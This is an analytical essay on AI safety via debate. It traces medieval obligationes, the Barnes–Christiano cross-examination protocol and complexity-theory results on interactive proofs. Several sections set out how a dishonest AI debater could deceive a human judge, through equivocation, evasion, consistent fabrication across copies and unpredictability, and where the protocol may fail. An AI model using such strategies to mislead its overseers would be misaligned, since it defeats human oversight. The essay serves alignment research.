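1. If a statement follows from the *positum* together with the respondent's earlier answers, he must grant it.
2. If it is incompatible with them, he must deny it.
3. If it is neither, it is "irrelevant", and he must answer according to what he knows of the real world, saying that he doubts it if he does not know.

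Denying a statement counts as granting its opposite.

In the standard example, the respondent is neither in Rome nor a bishop. He accepts the *positum* "you are in Rome". The opponent then proposes "you are not in Rome or you are a bishop". This neither follows from his being in Rome nor conflicts with it, since some people in Rome are bishops and some are not. He must therefore answer truthfully, and he grants the statement because he is not in fact in Rome. The opponent now proposes "you are a bishop". The respondent has accepted that he is in Rome, which rules out the first half of the statement he just granted, so he must grant the second half, that he is a bishop.

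The opponent can use the same trick to make the respondent concede almost anything. If *p* is a *positum* that the respondent knows to be false, and *q* is any statement compatible with it, the opponent proposes "not-*p* or *q*". The respondent has to grant it, and *q* follows. He has made no error, and his answers are consistent.

The respondent's answers also depend on the order of the questions. If the opponent had begun with "you are a bishop", the respondent would have denied it as irrelevant and false. He would then have had to deny "you are not in Rome or you are a bishop", although it is true, because it conflicts with the *positum* and his earlier denial. Each set of answers is internally consistent, but the two sets contradict each other.

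Some of Burley's successors disliked this. Richard Kilvington wanted the respondent to answer as he would if the *positum* were true. If the *positum* is "you are in Rome", the respondent should not grant that he is a bishop, because being in Rome would not make him one. Roger Swyneshed held that only the *positum* binds the respondent, so the respondent's other answers have no effect on later ones. Under his rules, the respondent grants "you are not in Rome or you are a bishop" but denies both halves. Burley's approach was the mainstream by the end of the fourteenth century.

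A designer of debates faces the same choice. If only a debater's opening claim binds it, as under Swyneshed's rules, the opponent gains little by showing that two later answers contradict each other. If every answer binds, as under Burley's, a long examination gives the opponent many more answers in which to find a contradiction, but an early mistake can also do more damage to an honest debater.

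Even Burley allows an answer to change. Suppose the *positum* is "the king is sitting or you are running", and the respondent, who is not running, doesn't know what the king is doing. He doubts that the king is sitting when first asked, and then denies that he is running. When he is asked about the king again, he must say that the king is sitting. Read (2013), in *Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles*, points out that these rules let a doubt become a yes or a no, but never let a yes become a no. A judge should likewise not treat a move from "I don't know" to "yes" as a contradiction.

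### What consistency proves

In Dutilh Novaes (2005), in *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance*, the respondent loses if he concedes a contradictory set of statements, and the opponent loses if the respondent stays consistent for the agreed time. Read reports her later argument that the respondent can always win, provided that the *positum* could be true. He begins with a single statement that does not contradict itself. When the opponent proposes another, there are three possibilities:

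- The new statement follows from what he has accepted, and adding it cannot create a contradiction.
- It conflicts with what he has accepted, so its opposite follows, and he adds that instead.
- It does neither, and he can safely add either the statement or its opposite.

His answers therefore stay consistent however long the questioning lasts. A liar in an AI debate can stay consistent even more easily, because nothing forces it to answer the irrelevant questions truthfully. If its opening claim could have been true, no series of questions can force it by logic alone to contradict itself.

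A respondent who tries to keep their answers consistent can still slip, because they must remember every answer and notice everything that follows from them. This becomes very hard as the list grows. A treatise from the 1330s, quoted by Read, compares a good respondent to a liar, who needs a good memory to avoid contradicting himself. Cross-examination catches liars who forget their answers or reason badly, and a more capable debater may make these mistakes less often.

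When a debater contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is false, but the contradiction does not show which or how many. If three answers conflict only when taken together, one, two or all three may be false. The judge needs some independent knowledge to identify the false ones. Someone who can see that the respondent in Paris is not a bishop, and who knows that "you are not in Rome or you are a bishop" is true, can conclude that "you are in Rome" is false. Holding a debater to its answers can therefore lead it from a claim the judge cannot check to one the judge can check. If the judge can check none of the answers, a consistent set of them might be entirely true or entirely false.

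Consistency may still be weak evidence of honesty if dishonest debaters contradict themselves more often than honest ones. Suppose honest debaters do so in 10 per cent of examinations and dishonest ones in 40 per cent, and the judge starts out thinking either equally likely. A contradiction should then make the judge 80 per cent confident that the debater is dishonest, and an examination without one should make the judge 60 per cent confident that the debater is honest. But if dishonest debaters become careful enough never to contradict themselves, an examination without a contradiction lowers the probability of honesty from 50 to about 47 per cent, and a judge who still rewards consistency would favour dishonest debaters.

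### Cryptographic commitment

In computer science, a "commitment" binds someone in advance without relying on rules or anyone's memory. A debater could choose an answer *m* and a long random string *r*, then publish *h* = *H*(*m*, *r*), where *H* is a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short code. When the debater later reveals *m* and *r*, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. With a suitable *H*, the debater cannot feasibly find a different answer that produces the same code, so it cannot change its answer after publishing *h*. The opponent also cannot work out the answer from the code. Without *r*, the opponent could compute the codes for "yes" and "no" and see which one matched.

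Sealed answers could be useful when neither debater should see the other's answer before giving its own. Michael and colleagues had a similar need when they hid each side's speech until both were in, though they could rely on their own software. The rules would still have to require exactly one sealed answer to each question, because a debater could otherwise seal both a "yes" and a "no" and open whichever suited it. A debater should also lose credit if it refuses to open its sealed answer.

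The scheme does not check the content of the message. A debater can seal "The survey covered the whole roof" just as securely when it is false, and opening it later proves only that the debater chose those words beforehand. The seal also does not fix what the words mean, so it would not have stopped the debater from reinterpreting "the whole roof". To prevent that, the debater would have had to seal its answers to every later question about what it meant, and nobody can list those questions in advance. An independent copy of the debater can answer them when they come up.

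## Cross-examining independent copies of a debater

In 2019, Elizabeth Barnes considered making debaters draw up a list of this kind. She, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving were running debates between people at OpenAI, and the dishonest debaters kept changing what they claimed to have meant. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, she explained that each debater would have written down at the start every claim it would want to use, and could then have argued only by pointing to items on its list. She gave this up because a debate can go in too many directions, and the opponent will look for a question that the list does not cover. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had once worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that did not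 know what had happened since.

### From evasion to equivocation

The debaters argued about puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short questions that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble melts. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, and the results were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate. The dishonest debater dodged awkward questions and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of its case. It could also break down the problem in a misleading way early on, then make claims that were each true but, given that breakdown, led to the wrong answer.

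Barnes asked Filan to imagine listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. Someone who does not know the physics, however attentive, cannot tell which alleged mistake to look into, but the physicists can. The team therefore changed the format so that the debaters themselves narrowed the argument.

In the new format, each debater supported its position with two to four claims, totaling at most 250 characters, and then objected to parts of the other's argument. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it, and the next round could be about a challenged objection alone. Whoever won the last round won the whole debate, so the judge had only one small claim to decide. To be cautious, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue.

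They later replaced that rule with one that made a debater give up a little of its score to choose where the debate went next, as Barnes and Christiano explain in *Debate update* (2020). An honest debater that knows where the flaw is wins those points back when the debate gets there, but a dishonest debater that keeps steering the debate into side issues loses points each time and never finds a flaw that would recover them.

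Narrowing the debate made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguous claims. A technical term is difficult to explain in 250 characters, and a round about a single claim leaves out the context needed to clarify it. Suppose a dishonest debater asserts X and says that X implies its conclusion, Y. X is true on one reading, but it implies Y only on another reading, which is false. If the opponent challenges X, the debater defends the true reading, and if the opponent challenges the implication, the debater switches to the false one. A judge who looks closely at only one of these claims may never notice the switch.

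If X had only two readings, the opponent could ask which one the debater meant and carry on. The problem becomes serious when X has more readings than the debaters have space to rule out. Barnes and colleagues found several for the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg". "The iceberg" may or may not include the air inside it. Its displacement may be the space that the ice takes up below the waterline or the water that its weight pushes aside. Even "weight" has two meanings, which differ slightly because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up a little. The judge can't simply rule against whoever is ambiguous, because an honest debater has the same 250-character limit and will also be ambiguous at times.

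### The rules

Barnes gave Filan a definition that deals with this: a statement means whatever the debater would have said it meant if asked immediately after writing it. The rules turn this definition into a procedure.

1. A debater picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. The system makes a copy of the debater that wrote the text, as it was directly after writing it.
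3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The questioner may ask a moderate number of times, for example ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
5. The question and the chosen answer go into the transcript in place of an argument from the questioner, with a label saying which debater was under examination.

A debater can also ask about an answer from an earlier cross-examination, so it can follow up on a vague reply. A quoted exchange takes the place of an argument, which gives a debater some reason to show only the exchanges that matter.

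In the simplest example, the dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The argument narrows to whether there are five primes up to 10, and the dishonest debater says there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Each count is right if "between" includes both ends, but the debater has counted 5 twice, since the first interval contains 2, 3 and 5 and the second contains 5 and 7.

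The honest debater first asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest debater objects to the claim that there are two. If the copy had included 5, there would have been two primes, and the honest debater would have objected that the counts for the two intervals cannot simply be added. Because the honest debater waits for the answer before choosing an objection, it can attack a false step whichever definition the copy gives.

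The iceberg debate works the same way. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes from a bubble in a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills out of the tub. Suppose the iceberg has 1,000 litres of ice weighing 900 kilograms and a 200-litre air bubble below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so, ignoring the weight of the air, the iceberg displaces 900 litres, 700 by ice and 200 by air. After water replaces the air, the iceberg sits lower and ice displaces all 900 litres. The ice displaces 200 litres more than before, but the total is unchanged, so no water spills.

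The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only to the ice. What it does next depends on the reply:

- If the copies usually say "only the ice", the claim that the displacement increases is true. The honest debater attacks the step from there to the spilled water, which requires the total to increase.
- If they usually say "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim about the iceberg sinking and displacing more, because the air does not sink with the ice but escapes.
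- If they refuse to answer or reject both options, the honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the evasion.

Barnes and colleagues say cross-examination looked promising in several practical cases, but their write-up gives no accuracy figure for it. They also report a theoretical result that, in an idealised model with debaters of unlimited ability, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from the complexity class PSPACE to NEXP, which computer scientists believe to be larger.

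### The dilemma for a dishonest debater

The examples illustrate a general argument that a dishonest debater will lose however its copies answer:

1. An argument for a false conclusion contains a flaw, such as a false claim or a word that two steps need in different senses.
2. The honest debater can work out what to ask in order to expose the flaw.
3. The copies cannot adapt their answers to the later debate, so they either give one answer consistently or give conflicting answers.
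4. If they give one answer, it leaves some step of the argument false, and the honest debater can attack that step.
5. If they give conflicting answers, the honest debater can quote the contradiction.
6. The judge will recognise the false step or the contradiction and rule against the dishonest debater.

The first premise is safe, because sound reasoning from true claims does not lead to a false conclusion. The others are less secure. Barnes and colleagues themselves call part of the argument "hand-wavy" and suspect that any dishonest strategy that does defeat cross-examination will probably combine evasion with inconsistency.

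Evasion is a problem for the third premise, because a copy can answer without saying anything definite. If asked whether the survey covered the whole warehouse roof, it might reply that the survey covered it "in the usual sense". This is not quite a refusal, so the debater would not lose the use of the claim. The opponent can ask another copy what "the usual sense" is, but may get another slightly vague reply. Each reply might look reasonable by itself, and the debate has a limited length, so it may end before any copy gives a definite answer.

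Commenters on the write-up discussed allowing only yes-or-no questions, which would leave less room for vagueness. One pointed out that a dishonest team could then agree to always answer "yes". The questioner could counter this by reversing the question at random, so that one respondent hears "Did the survey include the east wing?" and another hears "Did the survey leave out the east wing?" If both say "yes", they have contradicted each other. But some questions are hard to reverse without making the reversal obvious, and others contain a false assumption that an honest debater needs to be able to reject.

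A copy may also learn from the question itself that the opponent has noticed an ambiguity, such as whether the iceberg includes its air. This doesn't help the copy much if the opponent can still attack whichever step the answer makes false. But if the opponent asks late in the debate, after committing to attack one step, a copy that guesses which one can choose the meaning that makes that step true, even without having seen the later debate. The primes example avoids this danger because the questioning comes before the objections.

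### When every copy tells the same story

The fourth premise is most convincing for equivocation. In the iceberg argument, no single meaning of "displacement" makes every step true. Consistency therefore doesn't help the dishonest debater, because whichever meaning the copies all use, some step will be false and the honest debater will know which one.

A plain falsehood is different because every copy can repeat it without making any other step in the argument false. If every copy in the warehouse debate says that the engineer's survey covered the east wing, the opponent still needs outside evidence, such as the date on the survey, to refute the claim. Knowing exactly what each step means may not help when the argument is too long for either debater to find the faulty step.

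Copies of a debater that cannot communicate may still agree on a false story, because they run on the same trained model and have read the same text. If one copy invents a date for the survey, the others may well invent the same date. Police question suspects separately because two people who have not prepared will usually invent different details, but copies of a debater resemble each other much more closely than two suspects do. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of truth than agreement between independent witnesses, although isolating the copies does prevent them from adapting their answers to later events.

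The dishonest debater can also keep its copies consistent by stating the details in its opening argument, since every copy taken after that point has read them and can repeat them. The mechanism should encourage this kind of advance commitment, and it gives the opponent fixed claims to attack. But this helps the opponent only if it can show the judge what is wrong with those claims.

### Ten tries at one question

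The fifth premise has the opposite weakness, because honest debaters contradict themselves too. Some apparent contradictions are harmless. In one commenter's example, a correct argument uses *x* to stand for 4 in one place and 2 in another, because the debater has squared it in one of them. The rules handle this well because each question is about a particular statement and the copy has seen the surrounding text. Only conflicting answers about the same statement should count as a contradiction.

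Other contradictions result from the question. Another commenter worried about questions so obscure, and so irrelevant to the debate, that two honest respondents might well answer differently, such as more sophisticated versions of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. An opponent could use such a question to make an honest debater look inconsistent. The judge could guard against this by checking the debater's argument under each of the conflicting answers. If every step holds under either answer, the contradiction doesn't affect the argument. In the iceberg argument, by contrast, each answer makes a different step false.

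The most serious difficulty is that the questioner can ask a question about ten times and show only one answer. Barnes and colleagues allowed this to expose dishonest debaters that have not decided what they mean. If such a debater's copies answer at random, asking once may get only the convenient answer, while asking ten times will almost certainly get both. But asking repeatedly also gives an opponent ten chances to catch an honest debater in a slip.

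An answer is "stray" if it conflicts with the one that the debater's copies usually give. If a fraction *s* of answers are stray, and each copy's answer is independent of the others, the chance of at least one stray answer among *n* answers is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With ten answers, that chance is about 18 per cent for an honest debater with a stray rate of 2 per cent, and about 97 per cent for a dishonest debater with a rate of 30 per cent. The table shows how these chances change if the judge requires more than one stray answer.

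| Stray answers required, out of ten | Chance with a 2 per cent stray rate | Chance with a 30 per cent stray rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 18 per cent | 97 per cent |
| At least two | 1.6 per cent | 85 per cent |
| At least three | 0.1 per cent | 62 per cent |

Suppose these stray rates hold and the judge starts out thinking the debater is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. If the judge learns only that at least one of the ten answers was stray, it should be about 84 per cent confident that the debater is dishonest, rising to about 98 per cent if it learns that at least two were. Requiring a second stray answer therefore makes the evidence much stronger while missing only a few more dishonest debaters.

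The comparison assumes that the opponent asks only one question. If it asks five questions ten times each, it has fifty chances to find a slip, and the probability that the honest debater slips at least once rises to about 64 per cent. A judge who sees one quoted answer cannot tell how many others the opponent discarded. The simplest remedy would be for the transcript to record how many times the opponent asked each question and how many copies gave the quoted answer. That would keep most of the benefit of repeated questioning and make selective quotation much less misleading.

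Repeated questioning also depends on the copies' answers varying. A developer can run a language model so that it always chooses the most likely next word. Ten copies that receive the same text and question should then give essentially the same answer. The opponent would have to vary the wording of its question, and the judge would have to decide whether the different wordings meant the same thing.

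### Predicting the other debater

The second premise is that the honest debater can work out what to ask. This is easy when the argument depends on one word, but an argument may depend on more details than anyone could ask about. Suppose a dishonest debater gives a false total for 10,000 invoices and will name an amount for any invoice on request. The honest debater wants to know which half of the invoices contains an error. Finding out by questioning copies may take thousands of questions. If the honest debater already knows what the copies would say about each invoice, it can pick the half with an error, repeat this within that half, and reach a single invoice after about fourteen steps. It then needs to ask about only that invoice.

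Barnes and colleagues therefore assume that each debater can predict the other's answers. Each knows what the other would answer or, if the answers would vary, how often each answer would occur. They justify this assumption by pointing out that both debaters are copies of the same model.

A commenter objected that being a copy is not enough. If he and a copy of himself raced to solve different puzzles, he would concentrate on his own and would not know what the copy had discovered about the other. Someone explained in a reply under the write-up that the debaters should share their activations as well as their weights. The weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and the activations are the intermediate results it computes while working on a particular text. The two debaters would then share the same computation until the last stage. The person who replied was fairly uncertain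 about such details, but more uncertain about whether anything in this general direction would work.

Sharing activations answers the objection about puzzles, because the honest debater can then see the thinking behind the dishonest case. But two models from different companies could not share activations, and neither could two people. The models could still question each other's copies directly, so the primes and iceberg examples would work, but an argument with thousands of details would be much harder to cross-examine.

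### A game without an equilibrium

If the honest debater gains by predicting answers, the dishonest debater gains by being unpredictable. But the dishonest debater's copies must still agree with one another, or the opponent will quote the contradiction. It therefore needs answers that its copies can guess and its opponent cannot, even though the opponent is also a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues think this game has no equilibrium, meaning no combination of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy.

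They illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors for two teams of two. All four players are copies of one another, teammates must make the same move or lose, and they cannot secretly agree on one. If teammates each choose at random, they match only one time in three. Whatever the other team does, a team would do better by always playing some single move, because any mixture risks a mismatch. But if both teams always play the same move, at least one of them can do better by switching. If one plays rock and the other plays scissors, the team playing scissors should switch to paper. Then the team playing rock should switch to scissors, and so on.

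A shared secret would solve the teams' problem. The two members could privately roll one die and both follow the result, which would make them unpredictable to their opponents but not to each other. In a debate, however, a secret shared by a debater and its copies would defeat the mechanism's purpose by protecting dishonest answers from prediction.

Barnes and colleagues worry that training could become strange or unstable as a result. A dishonest debater might favour one definition until its opponent learned to attack it, then switch to another, without ever becoming more honest. This is not inevitable, because a model that found honest play could stay with it. An honest debater does not need to be unpredictable, since its argument should hold up even when the opponent knows exactly what it means. Whether training would reach honest play before getting caught in a cycle is an empirical question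 that the rock-paper-scissors game does not settle.

### The judge's assumption of honesty

The last premise concerns the judges, whom the researchers told that both debaters were trying to be convincing, but that exactly one was trying to be as helpful as possible and make true claims. A judge who accepts this can look for a lie instead of weighing two long cases, and can treat any claim that both debaters accept as true. Cross-examination adds to these agreed claims because either debater can force the other to take a position.

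Barnes and colleagues know that the assumption may be false, but argue that this does not affect which strategy is best. If the judge prefers a completely honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, regardless of how the judge would decide between two dishonest debaters.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that a sensible judge would behave this way. In *How should AI debate be judged?* (2020), he argues that a judge who simply gives an honest opinion about which answer is right would not decide for one debater just because the other was caught lying. Early in training, when both debaters argue badly, a lie by one of them is weak evidence about which answer is correct. Late in training, the judge may have learned that whoever answers first is nearly always right, and may treat a small lie from that debater as irrelevant. In the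 warehouse debate, conflicting answers about the east wing would damage the argument from the survey, but the roof might still be strong enough.

Christiano replied under Demski's post that the judge's instructions should depend on how much of the debate is left. With no rounds left, the judge should make its best guess. With some left, it should assume that the debaters could have defended any statement that nobody challenged. He accepted that this assumption would be false at the beginning of training. This did not satisfy Demski, who says in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that trusting unchallenged statements in this way requires "some strange behavior on the part of the human judge", who has to accept claims about enormous computations until somebody disproves them. He would prefer a judge who evaluates each claim on its merits, even though debate might then settle a smaller class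 of problems.

Demski's objection seems right as a description of how people judge, and it matters a good deal here because cross-examination often produces evidence that a debater has been inconsistent. The judge then needs a rule for using that evidence to decide the original question. The assumption of honesty provides one, but it is safest when the debate really does have an honest side. If the debater with the right answer has also exaggerated, the first debater to be caught may lose, and that could be the one with the right answer.

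The assumption may do better at rewarding gradual improvement than Barnes and colleagues feared. A commenter argued that when both debaters lie, the one who lies more often will tend to get caught first. Suppose one debater tells a detectable lie in a fifth of its turns and the other in a tenth, both speak at the same time, and the first detected lie ends the debate. The more frequent liar gets caught first in 64 per cent of debates, the other in 29 per cent, and both together in 7 per cent. A model would thus gain by lying less, even if it still lied sometimes. As the commenter noted, this depends on how far judges reward a debater for being right about irrelevant points, and a debater who gets caught will argue that the point was irrelevant.

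### Cross-examining people

Barnes and colleagues wanted to test the mechanism on human debaters before training AI systems with it. They could not restore a person to an earlier state, so they designed two substitutes.

In one version, the debaters go back to an earlier round instead of questioning copies. If Bob gives an answer Alice did not expect, they return to the round in which he made the statement. Bob confirms what he meant, and they replay the debate from there, with Alice free to make different moves. Once they finish a debate without going back, Alice has correctly predicted every answer she wanted to use, which has much the same effect as Bob committing himself in advance.

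This version relies on the debaters' good faith. A debater about to lose could keep going back, which in principle could make the debate exponentially long. The debaters also have to tell each other frankly what they mean so that unexpected answers are rare, which is difficult for a debater whose role is to lie. Barnes and colleagues considered relying on good faith acceptable because they only wanted to imitate, with people, incentives that they expected software to provide.

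The other version uses teams of two and requires less trust. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate. The debaters can write notes, which the judge doesn't see, about what they mean. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, she can challenge him. Bob's partner then comes in, reads the debate and the notes only up to the original statement, and answers the question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate so far, sees both answers without being told whose they are, and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate.

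The guess measures whether two answers differ in meaning. If Bob says "dog" and his partner says "canine", a word-by-word comparison would count this as a contradiction, but Alice's partner probably couldn't tell who had said which. If Bob has changed his meaning to suit the later debate, Alice's partner should be able to identify his answer because it fits that debate suspiciously well. Bob and his partner therefore do best to write clear notes at the start and stick to them.

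Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version, and commenters soon found ways to abuse it. Alice's partner can guess at random and be right half the time, so a debater whose chance of winning has fallen to 30 per cent should issue a challenge even if the opponent has been consistent. This is true even if a wrong guess loses the debate, because a 50 per cent chance is still better than 30 per cent. The challenge also lets Alice's partner read more of the debate than Bob's partner can, which could help Alice's team coordinate its own answers. If each debate allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team could use it early to keep the honest team from using it.

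One commenter suggested dropping the guess. Alice would instead ask a yes-or-no question and win if Bob and his partner answered differently. This removes the benefit of guessing at random, but it brings back the problem of abstruse questions. It also makes some tricks harder to catch. Suppose Bob claims to be thinking of a particular word but has not chosen one, so that he can change it whenever Alice gets close. If she asks whether there is a word in his notes, his partner may realise that Bob would say "yes" and say the same, whereas asking for the word itself would reveal much more.

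By December 2020 the researchers had simplified the team version. In the version Barnes and Christiano describe, a team-mate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answers the questions directly. The researchers also used a similar idea for the physics problems, whose wording sometimes had more than one reasonable interpretation. Debaters could ask a "question-definer" what a problem meant. This person saw their questions but not the debate, and so could not favour either side's interpretation.

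Testing continued after the original write-up, and in August 2020 Barnes advertised for volunteers who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed that a dishonest strategy could win. They would play the dishonest debater against trained honest debaters, and judges would have five minutes to decide the final round. Barnes said that if the volunteers found no weakness in the protocol itself, the team would probably recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The update four months later still lists cross-examination as the solution to ambiguity. By then, however, dishonest debaters had found arguments whose flaws neither side could locate, and knowing exactly what an opponent meant was no longer enough to refute these arguments.

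## What a weak questioner can establish in theory

Most theorems about questioning assume that the answerers can solve any problem, and show how much a questioner with little computing power could learn from them. They leave out the case where neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, so they are a poor guide to how real debates will go. They are still useful because they separate the effect of unpredictable questions from the effects of having an opponent and of isolating copies of a debater from each other.

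In these theorems the judge is a verifier and the answerers are provers. The verifier works in polynomial time, which means that for a question of *n* symbols it can take at most some fixed power of *n* steps, such as *n*³. Three classes of problem matter here:

- NP contains the problems whose solutions the verifier can check by itself once somebody has found them.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves.
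- NEXP contains the problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. When *n* is 100, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, so nobody could read such a solution.

| Who answers the verifier | What the verifier can decide | Does it need an honest opponent? | Does the result hold with a human-judgement oracle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prover | PSPACE | No | No |
| Two competing debaters | PSPACE | Yes | Yes |
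| Several isolated provers | NEXP | No | No |
| Two competing debaters and their copies | NEXP | Yes | Yes |

A human-judgement oracle is the theorists' model of human judgement, a box that answers queries and whose workings nobody can inspect.

### One untrusted prover

In an interactive proof, a single prover tries to convince a verifier of a claim. An honest prover should succeed when the claim is true, and no prover should have more than a small chance of succeeding when it is false. Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that the problems a verifier can decide this way are exactly those in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE.

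The proof builds on a procedure called the sum-check protocol, in which the prover claims to know the total of a polynomial over every combination of inputs 0 and 1. Take the polynomial *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x*²*y* + *x* + 2*y*, and do all arithmetic modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The four values are *g*(0, 0) = 0, *g*(0, 1) = 2, *g*(1, 0) = 1 and *g*(1, 1) = 4, so the total is 7. An honest prover shows this as follows:

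1. The prover claims that the total is 7.
2. It adds up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 while leaving *x* open, and sends the result, *s*(*x*) = *x*² + 2*x* + 2. The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = 2 + 5 = 7.
3. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 10 for *x*, say 4. Since *s*(4) = 26, which leaves 4, the prover now has to show that *g*(4, 0) + *g*(4, 1) = 4.
4. The prover sends *g*(4, *y*), which simplifies to 7*y* + 4. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 15, which leaves 4.
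5. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 9, and works out *g*(4, 9) for itself. It gets 1, the same as 7 × 9 + 4, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover falsely claims that the total is 8. It can't send the true *s*(*x*), whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so it has to send another polynomial, such as 2*x*² + 5*x* + 6, which passes the check for 8. The verifier rejects anything of higher degree than a quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. These two agree at 3 and 5. If the verifier picks either point, the prover can answer honestly from then on and its false claim will go undetected.

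If the verifier picks any of the other nine numbers, the prover still has to defend a false claim. At *x* = 4, for example, the prover's polynomial gives 3 but the true value is 4, so the prover must send a false line in the next round, such as 5*y* + 10. This line agrees with the true one only at *y* = 3, because two different lines agree at no more than one point. When the verifier picks 9, the false line gives 0 but the verifier's own calculation gives 1.

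The prover escapes detection with probability at most 2/11 + (9/11 × 1/11), or about 26 per cent. Replacing 11 with a prime close to a million lowers this bound to about three in a million. The verifier could have added up these four values without help, but a polynomial with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ values to add. For a polynomial of that size, the protocol takes 100 rounds, after which the verifier evaluates the polynomial once.

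The protocol would fail if the prover could predict the questions. A prover who knew that the verifier would pick 4 could send *x*² + 5*x* + 1, which passes the check for a total of 8 and has the correct value at 4, so no false claim would carry over to the next round. The random choice works because the prover has already fixed its polynomial and cannot reinterpret its answer.

The lying prover also never contradicts itself, since each answer passes the check against the one before. The verifier catches the lie by moving from a claim about the total, which it cannot check, to a claim about a single value, which it can. An opponent in the medieval disputations could expose a false *positum* in the same way, but had to find the right sequence of questions, whereas the verifier can ask random ones.

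The verifier can apply the protocol to questions of logic by turning formulas into polynomials. True is 1 and false is 0, so "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. The polynomial's total over all assignments of 0 and 1 to the variables is the number of assignments that make the formula true. Shamir's proof covers the rest of PSPACE by mixing sums with products and adding steps that keep the degree low.

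### Why the proof fails for human judgement

The verifier's last step was to calculate *g*(4, 9), although neither 4 nor 9 stands for true or false. It could do this because it can see how the formula is built. A human judge can say whether a survey covered the east wing of a warehouse, but not what the answer would be if one of the facts had a truth value of 4. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remark in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that using these methods on human judgement would require someone to "read the code" behind it.

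A result relativises if it holds whatever oracle the parties consult. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE does not relativise, citing 1994 work by Chang and colleagues and by Fortnow. They conclude that the classical theorems apply only to tasks with a precise mathematical definition, whereas developers who train a model to follow human intentions mostly have people's judgements of its outputs to work with.

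Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a human expert would approve every one. The prover says it is acceptable, but one clause is bad. A verifier who has the expert read 100 clauses at random will find the bad one only 1 per cent of the time. Questioning the prover further doesn't help, because it can say that every clause is fine without contradicting itself. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that a verifier can't efficiently check a single prover for oracle computations in general, and Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give much the same explanation for this result in *How to Avoid Debate*.

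An opponent who knows which clause is bad can point to it, so the expert has to read only that clause. Theorists add a second debater for this reason.

### Adding an opponent

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and asked what it could decide as the debate grew longer. If one debater, Alice, gives an argument and the judge checks it, the judge can decide problems in NP. If the other debater, Bob, may reply once, Alice needs an argument that succeeds whatever Bob says, and the judge can decide some problems that are probably harder. Each further exchange raises the difficulty of the problems the judge can decide by another level. When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE.

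One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

1. Alice divides her total into four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second count.
2. She divides the three into two from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the first count.
3. She divides the two into one prime among 8 and 9 and one among 10 and 11. Bob challenges the first count again.
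4. She says that the prime is 9, and the judge divides it by 3.

The judge has added a few small numbers and tested one number for primality. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the same method would take 100 rounds. At every stage, if Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her two counts must also be wrong, so Bob always has something to challenge.

A debate that the judge reads in full can decide only problems in PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues explain that a computer could find the best play by trying every possible move and backtracking, which needs only enough memory to hold one transcript.

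One prover facing random questions and two competing debaters therefore allow a verifier to decide the same class of problems, but under different assumptions. Debate needs no polynomial version of human judgement, because it ends with a single question that the judge can put to the oracle, so the result relativises. An interactive proof doesn't require the verifier to trust the prover, whereas in debate the judge has to assume that one debater will argue for the right answer and can locate the other's falsehoods. If Alice and Bob both said seven, the judge would have no reason to doubt it.

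### Adding independent copies

The halving method works only for claims short enough to write down exactly, such as a count of primes. Barnes and colleagues consider a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, whose memory holds more than the judge could read. A ledger with a million accounts presents the same difficulty. Suppose a billion transactions have changed it, and a dishonest debater misstates its final state.

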